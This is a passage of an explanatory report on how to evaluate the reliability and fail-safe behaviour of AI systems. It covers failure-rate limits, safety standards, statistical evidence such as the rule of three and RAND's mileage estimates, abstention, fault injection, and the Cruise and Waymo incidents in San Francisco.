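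With these limits, a supplier can make a claim that a tester could prove wrong, such as "at least 95% accuracy at every rotation up to 30 degrees". The tester can concentrate on conditions near the limits and on combinations of conditions, such as a dark image of a part at full rotation. The system can also reject photographs outside the limits while it is running.

A stated domain does not make the list complete, however. Nobody thought to list oil, so a photograph of an oily weld could meet all three limits and the model could still misjudge it. A random sample of real photographs can catch unlisted conditions, because they appear in it about as often as they do in use. If 1% of welds are oily, a sample of 500 has a 99% chance of including at least one and will include five on average. Rare conditions may not appear in the sample, so planned tests are better for the ones people already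 know about.

Suppliers can also make a system look more robust by narrowing its domain. If night is excluded, system A's plain average is 94% and B's is 91%, and both have a worst score of 90%. A now looks better, although neither system has changed. A robustness claim should therefore come with the share of the buyer's intended use that falls outside the domain, which is 3% for the site in the example.

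## How rare must failures be, and how much evidence shows that they are?

The 80% minimum for night-time accuracy that ruled out camera system A was an assumption. In practice, someone has to decide how much failure is acceptable and then show that the system stays within that limit. A few hundred images are enough to check an 80% minimum, but a limit of one failure per million hours is much harder to check, because a device that just meets it will run for an average of 114 years between failures.

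### What makes a failure tolerable

How much failure people accept depends mainly on how severe the harm is, whether anyone can undo it, who suffers it and what the system replaces.

| | Assistant that drafts emails | Heart-rhythm alert on a watch | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Usually a clumsy or wrong sentence | A missed problem may lead to a stroke; a false alert causes worry and a test | Injury or death |
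| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, until the user sends the email | A false alert, yes; a stroke, often not | Often not |
| Who suffers it | Mostly the user | The wearer | Passengers, and other road users who never chose the risk |
| What it replaces | Writing without help | For most wearers, no monitoring | A human driver |
| A plausible limit | A few poor drafts a day | Many missed cases but few false alerts | Fewer serious crashes than human drivers |

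A missed heart problem is far worse than a bad email, yet people may accept a smartwatch alert that misses many cases, because most wearers would otherwise have no monitoring. Apple's hypertension alerts, for example, miss most cases. This reasoning doesn't apply to wearers who skip a check-up because the watch hasn't alerted them. For them, the watch has replaced a proper measurement, so it should be about as accurate as one.

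An email assistant would need a much stricter limit on failures if a nurse used it to calculate doses. The limit should also depend on how often the system is used. If one answer in a million is dangerous, a service that answers a billion requests a day gives 1,000 dangerous answers daily.

### Safety integrity levels

Makers of industrial machinery use safety integrity levels (SILs) to limit how often a safety function, such as an emergency stop, may fail dangerously. The general standard, IEC 61508, has four levels. The limits below come from the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs and *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020).

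| Level | Functions needed at most once a year | Functions in frequent or constant use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 failure in 10 uses | 1 failure in 100,000 hours |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million hours |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million hours |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million hours |

Car makers use a related scheme with levels A to D, where D is the strictest. They score how severe the injuries could be (1 to 3), how likely the situation is (1 to 4) and how hard it would be for the driver to keep control (1 to 3). The table that Lohn reproduces amounts to adding the three scores. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A, while lower totals get no level. An airbag that inflates by accident is a level D fault, and the failure of both rear lights is level A. Removing the driver can raise a fault by two levels, for example from A to C, because nobody can then correct it.

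The main objection is that the failure rates suit hardware better than software. Pilz's *IEC 62061*, a summary of a related standard for machinery, applies the hourly limits to random hardware failures, such as a relay that wears out. Software doesn't wear out, and a model may make the same mistake every time it gets the same input. Its failure rate therefore depends on how often inputs that cause mistakes occur, which varies from site to site. Lohn quotes a US military standard, which states that determining the failure probability of a software function is "difficult at best". ISO/IEC, the international standards bodies, are writing a specification on functional safety and AI, but the part with worked examples was still a committee draft in April 2026.

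### How AI error rates compare with these limits

In 2020 Lohn compared these limits with the error rates of well-known AI models. The best ImageNet classifiers named the right object in just under 90% of pictures and included it in their top five guesses in well over 90%. Even the top-five error rate was above 1 in 100, which would meet only level 1, and only for a function that people rarely need. A classifier that processed ten images a second would have to be right 99.999997% of the time to average one error per 1,000 hours, the loosest limit that Lohn lists for aviation.

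The comparison counts every wrong label as a dangerous failure, although confusing two breeds of dog rarely hurts anyone. A deployed system can also be much safer than its model. Google's eye-screening system in India, for example, missed severe cases at a level 1 error rate, but those patients still got a referral.

At an average of 25 mph, Waymo's 271 million driverless miles would take about 11 million hours. Three serious crashes in that time is a rate of one per 3.6 million hours, which is within the level 2 limit even though the cars must have misread many individual camera images. This rate doesn't show that the cars meet level 2, because crash counts leave out dangerous failures in which nobody is hit.

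Lohn describes three ways to build a safe system from an unreliable model: adding independent components, letting a person intervene, and restricting where the system operates. Evaluating any of these requires evidence about the whole system, because the model's error rate does not reflect them.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British health and safety law generally requires employers to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) rather than meet a set failure rate. According to *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide from the UK's workplace safety regulator, HSE, a company must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. For example, £1 million would be grossly disproportionate for sparing five workers bruised knees, but not for preventing an explosion that could kill 150 people.

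Most decisions fall between these extremes. Suppose a second sensor for a fleet of warehouse robots costs £3 million and would prevent injuries valued at £1 million. The sensor would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but ALARP may still require it, depending on whether a cost three times the benefit counts as grossly disproportionate. UKOPA (2025), a pipeline operators' association, objects in its guidance that HSE insists on gross disproportion without defining it. HSE does say that the acceptable ratio of cost to benefit rises with the size of the risk.

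In most cases, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) judges whether a risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) by asking whether the company follows established good practice, rather than by calculating the costs and benefits of reducing the risk further. That works less well for AI, because a new technology may have no established practice. ALARP is still a useful addition to a numerical limit, because a company that has met its limit would otherwise have no reason to fix a known fault, even if the fix were cheap.

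### As safe as a careful and competent driver

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles for driverless cars that aim for at least the safety of "careful and competent human drivers". The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, proposes exactly that level as the minimum. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to the government's *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026). This standard is stricter than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. A draft United Nations regulation uses almost the same standard.

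Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the standard of a careful and competent driver was too low for machines that never get tired. Others replied that a higher standard would delay cars that could already save lives. More basically, nobody knows the crash rate of a careful and competent driver. The UK government considered but rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Early deployments will be too small to produce enough data, police records are unreliable in some areas, and collision figures become available only after the decision to authorise a car.

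The draft instead lists ten principles, mostly about behaviour, such as reacting early to hazards and obeying temporary roadworks signs. Examiners can test these behaviours before release, but the approach assumes that cars that drive well in tests will also have fewer crashes. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete definition for one type of system, under which a driver is careful and competent if they drive well enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

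An overall improvement could also hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. If driverless cars prevented 100 deaths among passengers but caused 20 more among cyclists, total deaths would fall by 80. One of the draft principles is therefore that developers should avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act also sets no numerical thresholds. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their life. A provider can't tell from the word "appropriate" whether 95% accuracy is enough. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it.

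The EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems, partly because the technical standards that should give more detail are not ready. The amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards on how providers can comply, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026).

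### Tolerances for wrong output

UK financial regulators require firms to set an impact tolerance for each important service, which is the most disruption they could accept. Shelby (2026) argues in *The AI Resilience Gap* that a tolerance expressed only as downtime misses the typical failure of an AI system, which keeps answering on time while its answers get worse. For example, after a lender moves into a new group of customers, its credit-scoring model might still score every application promptly but judge the new group badly.

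Suppose the lender handles 10,000 applications a day. A four-hour outage delays about 1,700 decisions. If the model instead gets an extra 3% of decisions wrong and nobody notices for 30 days, it makes 9,000 additional wrong decisions, and the lender records no downtime.

Shelby proposes that firms also set a tolerance for wrong output, the level of inaccuracy at which they would treat a service as failed and switch to a fallback, such as a fixed set of rules or trained staff. They would detect the decline by watching for changes in the inputs and regularly testing the model on cases with known answers. Staff can serve as a fallback only if the firm keeps enough people who can still do the work, which adds to the cost of handing cases over.

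The proposal doesn't include a method for choosing the threshold, and Shelby illustrates it only with invented cases. Shelby acknowledges that monitoring is much harder when an outside company hosts the model and can change it without notice. A tolerance for wrong output needs to specify the period over which errors are averaged as well as an error rate, because a limit of 2% averaged over a year would allow one month in which 24% of decisions were wrong if the other eleven were perfect.

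### The rule of three

Once someone has set a limit, an evaluator needs evidence that the system meets it. Suppose a system runs for $n$ hours without failing. If it has the same small probability $p$ of failing in every hour, and the hours are independent, the chance of such a perfect record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

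$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

According to the rule of three, if a system runs for $n$ hours without failing, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most $3/n$ per hour. If the true rate were higher, a failure-free run of that length would happen less than 5% of the time. To support a limit of one failure per million hours, an evaluator needs 3 million failure-free hours, which is 342 years for one device or 125 days for 1,000. For the SIL 4 limit of one failure per 100 million hours, the same 1,000 devices would have to run for 34 years.

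Failures during the test raise the requirement:

| Failures observed | Hours needed to support one failure per million hours | Time for 1,000 devices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 125 days |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 198 days |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 262 days |
| 3 | 7.8 million | 323 days |

The evaluator has to choose a row before the test starts. Suppose a company plans for 3 million hours, sees one failure and extends the test to 4.7 million. The system then has two chances to pass, so one that fails on average once per million hours would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

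A system also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true rate is exactly one failure per million hours, it has a 5% chance of running for 3 million hours without a failure. If it is ten times as reliable, the chance is 74%.

The result is an upper bound and can be far above the true rate. Drug researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can make such effects look more common than they are. A drug that never causes a rash still gets an upper bound of 1 in 100 after a trial of 300 people. Small samples limit AI studies in the same way. In the Indian eye-screening study, roughly 150 patients had severe disease and a usable photograph, and the system referred all of them. That supports a claim that it fails to refer at most 2% of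 such patients.

### RAND's estimate for driverless cars

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, showing that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than that takes

$$\frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

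without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. More ambitious claims need far more driving, while claims about injuries and crashes need less because those events are more common:

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
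| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than for human drivers (80% chance of showing it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving alone before releasing them. Waymo's experience fits this conclusion, since the company reached 271 million driverless miles only by running a taxi service. The required distance also depends on which drivers the cars are compared with. If the benchmark is careful and competent drivers, and they cause deaths at half the average rate, the distance rises from 275 million miles to 550 million.

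*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND's model, like those of Mobileye and Volvo, uses a bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The 275 million figure doesn't depend on the bell curve, and the 11 billion figure is fairly reliable because it assumes about 99 deaths. But the objection is right for cars much safer than human drivers. For a car with an 80% lower death rate, RAND's formula gives 177 million miles, less than the 275 million needed even if nobody dies. An exact calculation gives about 580 million.

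### Prior evidence and software updates

The rule of three does not account for anything the evaluator knew before the test. For example, engineers may have thoroughly checked a simple backup system that can bring a car to a safe stop. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows how such knowledge can reduce the mileage needed in testing.

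They start with the assessor's confidence $\theta$, before road testing, that the car meets an engineering goal of being 100 times as safe as human drivers. They then assume the worst case for everything else. If the car misses the goal, its death rate is just above the human rate $p$, which makes it the hardest unsafe car to detect. If it meets the goal, its rate $\epsilon$ is exactly one hundredth of $p$.

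To be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, the assessor needs odds of 19 to 1. The odds start at $\theta/(1-\theta)$ and rise with every mile without a death, because an unsafe car would be less likely to achieve such a record. The number of miles needed is

$$n = \frac{1}{p - \epsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{19\,(1-\theta)}{\theta}\right)$$

| Confidence before road testing | Miles needed without a death |
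|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

An assessor who starts out 50% sure that the car is 100 times as safe as a person needs almost exactly RAND's mileage. Starting at 90% cuts that mileage by three quarters, but only if the assessor can justify that confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how often similar systems that passed similar checks turned out to be safe. A single death would also eliminate the advantage, raising the required mileage from 69 million to about 1.6 billion by the same method.

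All these figures assume that the car and its surroundings stay the same. In practice, developers update the software many times over such distances. Counting all the old miles would ignore the possibility that an update made the car worse, and discarding them would waste evidence. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much more driving a new version needs after the old one has covered 69 million miles without a death:

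| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

Even a 1% doubt about the update requires 19 million miles of driving. The same figures apply when a company moves an unchanged car to a new city and is 99% or 80% sure that the new roads are no more dangerous. A company that releases an update every month is unlikely to drive 19 million miles on each version, so it needs other evidence that the update did no harm.

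### Rare conditions and simulation

A long record can contain very little experience of a rare condition. In a 2016 email discussion of RAND's report between two safety engineers, one calculated that 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each would be enough to compare crash rates. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, added that the cars would have to meet the same range and frequency of conditions as human drivers do. If one Waymo mile in 10,000 is a closed-lane mile, as assumed earlier, a record of 275 million miles includes only 27,500 closed-lane miles. With no failures on those miles, the upper bound on the closed-lane failure rate is about one per 9,200 miles.

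Simulation can help because developers can run the rare condition as often as they like. The failure rate that a condition contributes is

$$\text{failures per mile} = \text{encounters per mile} \times \text{failures per encounter}$$

Suppose a car meets a closed lane once every 10,000 miles and gets through 30,000 varied simulated closures without failing. The upper bound on its failure rate is then one per 10,000 closures, so closed lanes add at most one failure per 100 million miles. That is close to the rate of deaths in human driving. A road test would need at least 300 million miles to support the same claim.

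The calculation assumes that the developer knows how often closures occur, which requires road data, and that simulated closures are as difficult and varied as real ones. If the simulator always marks closures with neat rows of cones, 30,000 successes are little evidence that the system can handle a lane closed by a single parked truck. Comparing some simulated results with real ones can reveal such errors. Zhao and colleagues use simulation to establish prior confidence, which the road test then has to confirm. This is safer than adding simulated miles to real ones.

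### Failures with a shared cause

The rule of three also assumes that failures are independent. A thousand devices running for 125 days provide 3 million hours of operation, but they all run the same software during the same four months. If the software fails in freezing weather and the test runs from May to September, none of the devices will fail during the test, but all of them may fail on the same winter night.

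In the worst case, all 1,000 devices respond to the same events, as trading programs reading the same price feed might. The test then amounts to 3,000 independent hours, and the upper bound is one failure per 1,000 hours instead of one per million. Spreading the test over different seasons, sites and users makes the hours more independent, even if the total stays the same.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines how correlation between test results affects the amount of evidence needed to show that software is reliable. In its driverless-car example, more failures require more testing to restore confidence, and failures in a row require more testing than the same number spread out. A run of failures suggests a shared cause that could produce more of them.

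Backup components also help less when the same cause can disable both. Two components that each fail once in 1,000 uses would fail together once in a million uses if they were independent. If 5% of each component's failures have a cause that disables both, such as glare that blinds two cameras, they will fail together about once in 20,000 uses. The car industry's standard lets makers build a level D function from two level B components only if the two are properly independent, which two models trained on the same images probably aren't.

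### Near misses

Near misses, such as emergency braking or passing very close to a pedestrian, are much more common than crashes, so evaluators can measure their rate quickly. From 1,000 independent near misses, they can estimate the rate to within about 6%. But to predict crashes, they also need to know how many near misses occur for each crash. If that ratio could be anywhere from 50 to 200, 1,000 near misses correspond to between 5 and 20 crashes, and recording more near misses will not narrow this fourfold range.

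Human drivers' ratio of crashes to deaths may not apply to driverless cars. US drivers in RAND's data had about 174 reported crashes for every death. A driverless car might have far fewer minor bumps but occasionally fail to see a pedestrian while driving at full speed, so its crashes would be rarer and more often fatal. A software update can also change the ratio of hard stops to crashes, since a car that brakes earlier may make more hard stops but have fewer crashes.

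Zhao and colleagues raise a similar objection to extrapolating the trend in disengagements. They consider such forecasts useful for planning tests but not for deciding whether a car is safe. Near misses are most useful for finding faults early. A single recording of a car driving between the cones of a closed lane shows that the fault exists, long before anyone could measure how often it causes deaths.

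## How can we measure whether a system fails safely?

Two systems can fail equally often but do very different amounts of harm. If mud covers the camera of a delivery robot, one model may stop and call for help while another drives on and hits someone. A system fails safely when it or its operator notices the problem, limits the harm and recovers. Accuracy scores and crash rates do not measure this, so an evaluator has to cause failures, or wait for them, and record what happens next.

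### Four stages to score

Suppose a tester covers the delivery robot's camera 200 times on a closed course:

| Stage | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | Share of faults detected | 180 of 200 |
| Limit the harm | Share of detected faults with no collision | 162 of 180 |
| Move to a fallback | Share of those in which the robot reaches a safe state within 5 seconds | 146 of 162 |
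| Recover | Share of those in which it is back at work within 10 minutes | 131 of 146 |

Each stage succeeds about 90% of the time, but the system handles only 131 of the 200 failures, or 66%, correctly at every stage. The score for each stage shows engineers where the other 69 go wrong. The 20 undetected faults need a separate count because no fallback starts if nothing detects the problem.

A detection rate means little without the number of false interventions in normal use, since a robot that stops every minute would catch every fault. If a robot stops needlessly 12 times in 1,000 hours and also stops for the one real camera failure in that time, 12 of its 13 stops are needless, and staff may start to override them.

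Evaluators should measure the time to a safe state from the start of the fault, not from its detection. If a robot moving at 2 metres a second takes one second to detect a fault and another to brake, it travels about 3 metres before stopping. Evaluators should also report the slowest cases alongside the average, because an average of 2 seconds could include a few stops that took 10 seconds.

Some systems can keep working in a reduced mode. For example, a delivery robot that loses one of its two cameras might continue at half speed and make 60% of its usual deliveries, which means it keeps 60% of its function. An evaluator also has to check that the reduced mode is safe, by measuring how often the robot collides with things at half speed with one camera.

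### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is the most common fallback, but it isn't always safe. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on robots, gives as examples a robot that is balancing, carrying a load or in physical contact with a person. A two-legged robot that cuts its motors mid-step will fall over, so it would do better to finish the step and crouch.

For driverless cars, the usual fallback is a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite the name, the industry's definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith wants the definition to set a minimum standard, so that a car that simply pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, might not qualify as being in a minimal risk condition.

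Protective shutdowns can also be dangerous when several happen together. *Robust AI*, a chapter of an online textbook, quotes a 2015 warning from the US aviation regulator about the Boeing 787. If the aircraft's four main generator control units started up at the same time and ran for 248 days, all four would enter failsafe mode at once, and the aircraft would lose all AC power, even in flight. Shutting down one faulty unit is sensible, and a test of one unit would show the fallback working as designed.

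### Handing uncertain cases to a person

A model that only gives answers, such as one that reads medical images, can fail safely by passing a case to a person instead of answering. Researchers call this abstention. The share of cases the model answers is its coverage, and the error rate among those answers is its selective risk.

Suppose a model classifies 1,000 camera images and gives staff the 200 it is least confident about. Each error carries a penalty of 100, and each handover carries a penalty of 5.

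| | Clear weather | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 1,000 cases | 80 | 200 |
| Errors among the 200 handed over | 60 | 50 |
| Errors among the 800 answered | 20 (2.5%) | 150 (18.75%) |
| Cost with no handovers | 8,000 | 20,000 |
| Cost with 200 handovers | 3,000 | 16,000 |
| Cost of handing over everything | 5,000 | 5,000 |

In clear weather, choosing 200 cases at random would remove 16 errors on average, so choosing by confidence is almost four times as effective. In fog, the model makes more mistakes, and its confidence hardly helps to find them. A random choice would remove 40 errors, while choosing by confidence removes 50.

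If a handover costs 5 and an error costs 100, handing a case over is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 5%. In clear weather, only 2.5% of the model's 800 answers are wrong, so the model should answer those cases itself. In fog, 18.75% are wrong, and handing over every case costs much less. These costs assume that staff make no mistakes. If staff got 5% of cases wrong, handing over every case in fog would cost 10,000, still less than the 17,000 for handing over 200.

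Handing over everything takes five times as much staff time and leaves the operator with no automation. *Certify or Refuse* (2026), which develops guarantees for abstention, calls this outcome "a no-automatic-answer guarantee, not a success". Evaluators should therefore always report coverage with the error rate.

The system in the example hands over the same number of cases in both kinds of weather. Many systems instead hand over every case below a fixed confidence threshold, so the number changes with conditions. If fog lowers the model's confidence, staff might suddenly receive 600 cases instead of 200. If its confidence doesn't drop, staff get no extra cases and no warning.

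### The risk-coverage curve

An evaluator who doesn't yet know how many cases staff can handle can plot selective risk at every level of coverage. To draw this risk-coverage curve, the evaluator sorts the cases from most to least confident and calculates the error rate $R_k$ among the first $k$ cases, for every $k$. The area under the curve is the average of these rates:

$$AURC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k$$

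If a model's answers to five cases, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong, the error rates over the first one, two, three, four and five answers are 0, 0, 33%, 25% and 40%. The area is the average of these rates, 19.7%. If both wrong answers came last, the rates would be 0, 0, 0, 25% and 40%, and the area would be 13%. The difference of 6.7 points, called the excess area, measures how much ranking wrong answers above right ones adds to the area. Without that subtraction, a more accurate model would tend to get a better score even if its confidence were a poorer guide to its mistakes.

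The area gives equal weight to every level of coverage, including levels that nobody would use. An operator with enough staff to check 20% of cases should compare models at 80% coverage.

A confidence score can be well calibrated and still rank answers badly. A score is calibrated when the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. In clear weather, a model that was right 92% of the time and stated 92% confidence in all 1,000 answers would be perfectly calibrated, but every answer would have the same score, so the scores could not be used to choose which 200 to hand over. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) shows that common methods for correcting calibration have little effect on abstention, because they rescale the scores, for example by lowering all of them, and rarely change their order.

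Calibration matters for setting the threshold at which cases are handed over. If an operator wants to hand over every case with more than a 5% chance of error, the cases that the system rates at 5% need to turn out wrong about 5% of the time.

### Whether confidence holds up when conditions change

On familiar images, simple confidence scores work fairly well. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a classifier on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 that got 7.1% of the test images wrong. Under a rule based on how evenly it spread its probabilities over the classes, the classifier answered 84.8% of the images and got 2.05% of those wrong. The images it handed over contained about three quarters of its original errors. Adding a measure of how far an image's internal features lay from those typical of its class made the results worse.

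Gogulapati used 1,000 labelled images to choose a threshold that guarantees, with 95% confidence, an error rate of at most 5%. Such guarantees need a lot of data. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, a single rule chosen in advance would have to answer 59 labelled images without a mistake. Gogulapati compared 315 rules, some of which could look good by luck, so each had to answer at least 171. With only 250 labelled images available, the rules that used feature distance could not meet the 5% target.

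The guarantee covers only new images from the same source. The study trained just one model and included no fog or other changes. The method in *Certify or Refuse* adjusts the guarantee for a new site using unlabelled inputs collected there. It assumes that any given input is as likely to cause an error at the new site as at the old one, and that no kind of input is more than a set number of times as common at the new site as at the old one. If the labelled data contain no fog, the second assumption fails at a foggy site, and the method cannot give a guarantee.

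Rabanser and Papernot found that a change in the data adds a separate loss that better calibration does not remove. They recommend training methods that account for such changes. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) describes abstention when inputs change as critical but underexplored.

A second approach is to detect unfamiliar inputs directly, but the best detector varies from one setting to another. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) compared five detectors, and the best one changed in 7 of 13 deployment settings. One of them, which measures distance from known classes, worked better when each class formed a tight cluster and worse on ImageNet's broad range of images. A buyer therefore can't rely on a detector's ranking from someone else's benchmark.

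*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that many detectors have a more basic problem, which is that they rely on the uncertainty of a model trained only to tell known classes apart. A model that sorts cats from dogs may label a fox as a dog with high confidence, because a fox looks much more like a dog than like a cat. The model's confidence measures only how much better one label fits than the other, so it can be high even when neither is right.

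A detector that catches every unfamiliar input could still miss errors, because a model may get some ordinary images wrong. It might also hand over many foggy images that the model would classify correctly. Evaluators should therefore count how many errors a detector catches for each case it hands over.

Operators could also try to estimate a model's overall accuracy in new conditions and switch to a fallback when the estimate gets too low. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested ten estimation methods on 29 datasets, with 1,444 trained models. The methods worked for some changes, such as synthetic corruption, but not for all complex real-world changes.

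In the fog example, a cheap visibility sensor might work better than any of these scores. It could make the system hand over every image in fog, at a cost of 5,000 instead of 16,000, without relying on the model to detect its own mistakes. The sensor would not help with conditions that nobody expected.

### Fault injection

Waiting for parts to fail is slow, so testers break them on purpose and record how the rest of the system responds. This is called fault injection. For a delivery robot that can ask remote staff for help, the tests might include:

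| Part | What the tester does | What it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Repeats the last picture | A frozen image that still looks normal |
| Memory | Changes one bit in the model's weights | Electrical interference |
| Processor | Slows it by 30% | Overheating |
| Network | Delays or drops messages | A crowded mobile network |
| Remote staff | Leaves requests unanswered | Too many requests at once |

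For each run, the tester records when the fault began, when the system detected it, and what the system did. The record should also include how long the robot took to reach a safe state, how close it came to any person or object, and whether it recovered. A matching run without the fault shows which changes the fault caused.

The comparison also reveals silent failures, in which the system carries on without an error message. *Robust AI* describes a fault at Facebook that occasionally made a program calculate the size of a valid file as zero. The program couldn't decompress those files, so their contents went missing from a database. The fault was hard to diagnose because it came and went.

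Temporary faults are about 1,000 times as common as permanent ones, according to *Robust AI*, so a test that only unplugs a system's camera would miss most faults. An image that freezes for half a second could be harmless on an empty path but dangerous at a crossing, so testers need to vary when a fault occurs as well as the type of fault.

The results of fault-injection tests depend heavily on which faults the testers choose. Mild faults may not separate good systems from poor ones, which may be a weakness of Rabanser and colleagues' tests of AI agents. The number of runs matters too. If a robot responds safely to all 30 injections of one fault, its rate of dangerous responses to that fault could still be as high as 10%, according to the rule of three (at 95% confidence).

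Safeguards can cause failures by using computing power. *Robust AI* estimates that continuous monitoring adds 5% to 15% to the computing load. If a model needs 30 of the 33 milliseconds between camera frames, a 15% increase raises that to 34.5, and the device can't finish processing one frame before the next arrives. Testers should therefore measure speed with every safeguard running.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

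Fault injection would probably not have revealed the problem in the best-known failure of a driverless car's fallback, because investigators found no broken hardware or software. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her. Koopman pieced together what happened next from the investigators' reports:

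| Time after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 1.78 seconds | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 seconds | It starts moving again, to pull over |
| Within 5 seconds | Remote staff connect and see it already pulling over |
| 5.8 seconds | The car detects that a wheel is slipping and begins to slow down |
| 8.8 seconds | It stops for good, with the pedestrian underneath |

The car dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software could respond to a collision by either keeping the car where it was or pulling it out of traffic. It wrongly classified this collision as a side impact and pulled the car over. The wheel-slip response probably prevented worse injuries, since the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. One of the car's side cameras showed her legs the whole time, but the software never detected that a person was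 trapped.

A test that recorded only the time to a standstill would have scored this failure as a stop in under two seconds. The definition of a safe state has to cover the people nearby as well as the car, and the test should keep timing until the car no longer puts them at risk.

Koopman argues that the car should have waited briefly for remote staff before moving. The staff connected within five seconds, so the delay to traffic would have been small. Koopman suggests that earlier criticism of Cruise cars for blocking streets may have encouraged the company to make them move out of the way quickly.

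Cruise's staff also responded poorly. A bystander called the emergency services, and there is no sign that the company did. Cruise first labelled the crash minor. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's report on the company's response, which Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator, quotes an employee who said that staff abandoned the incident plan because it was "too manually intensive". An evaluation of recovery should therefore include unannounced drills for the people involved.

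Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles, so they had about a 5% to 39% chance of having at least one such collision. Simulation was the only practical way to find the fault in advance, and someone would have had to think of simulating a person lying under the car. Cruise recalled all 950 of its driverless systems and said that the car would have stayed still with the new software, but that doesn't show how well the software would recognise other kinds of collision.

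### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

Two years later, Waymo's cars caused problems in the same city by staying still. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but a surge of requests created a backlog. Cars waiting for an answer added to the traffic jams, and Waymo eventually suspended the service.

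The Voice of San Francisco reports that the cars managed well early in the blackout, before requests overloaded the remote staff in the evening. A test of one car, or of a short outage, could have shown the fallback working and missed the overload.

SFCTA, the county transportation authority, says that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, which may count some cars more than once. People had to move at least 63 cars by hand.

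By those figures, about 96% of the stoppages ended without anyone having to move the car. That rate doesn't account for where the cars stopped or for how long. SFCTA says Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and waited 53 minutes on one call, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

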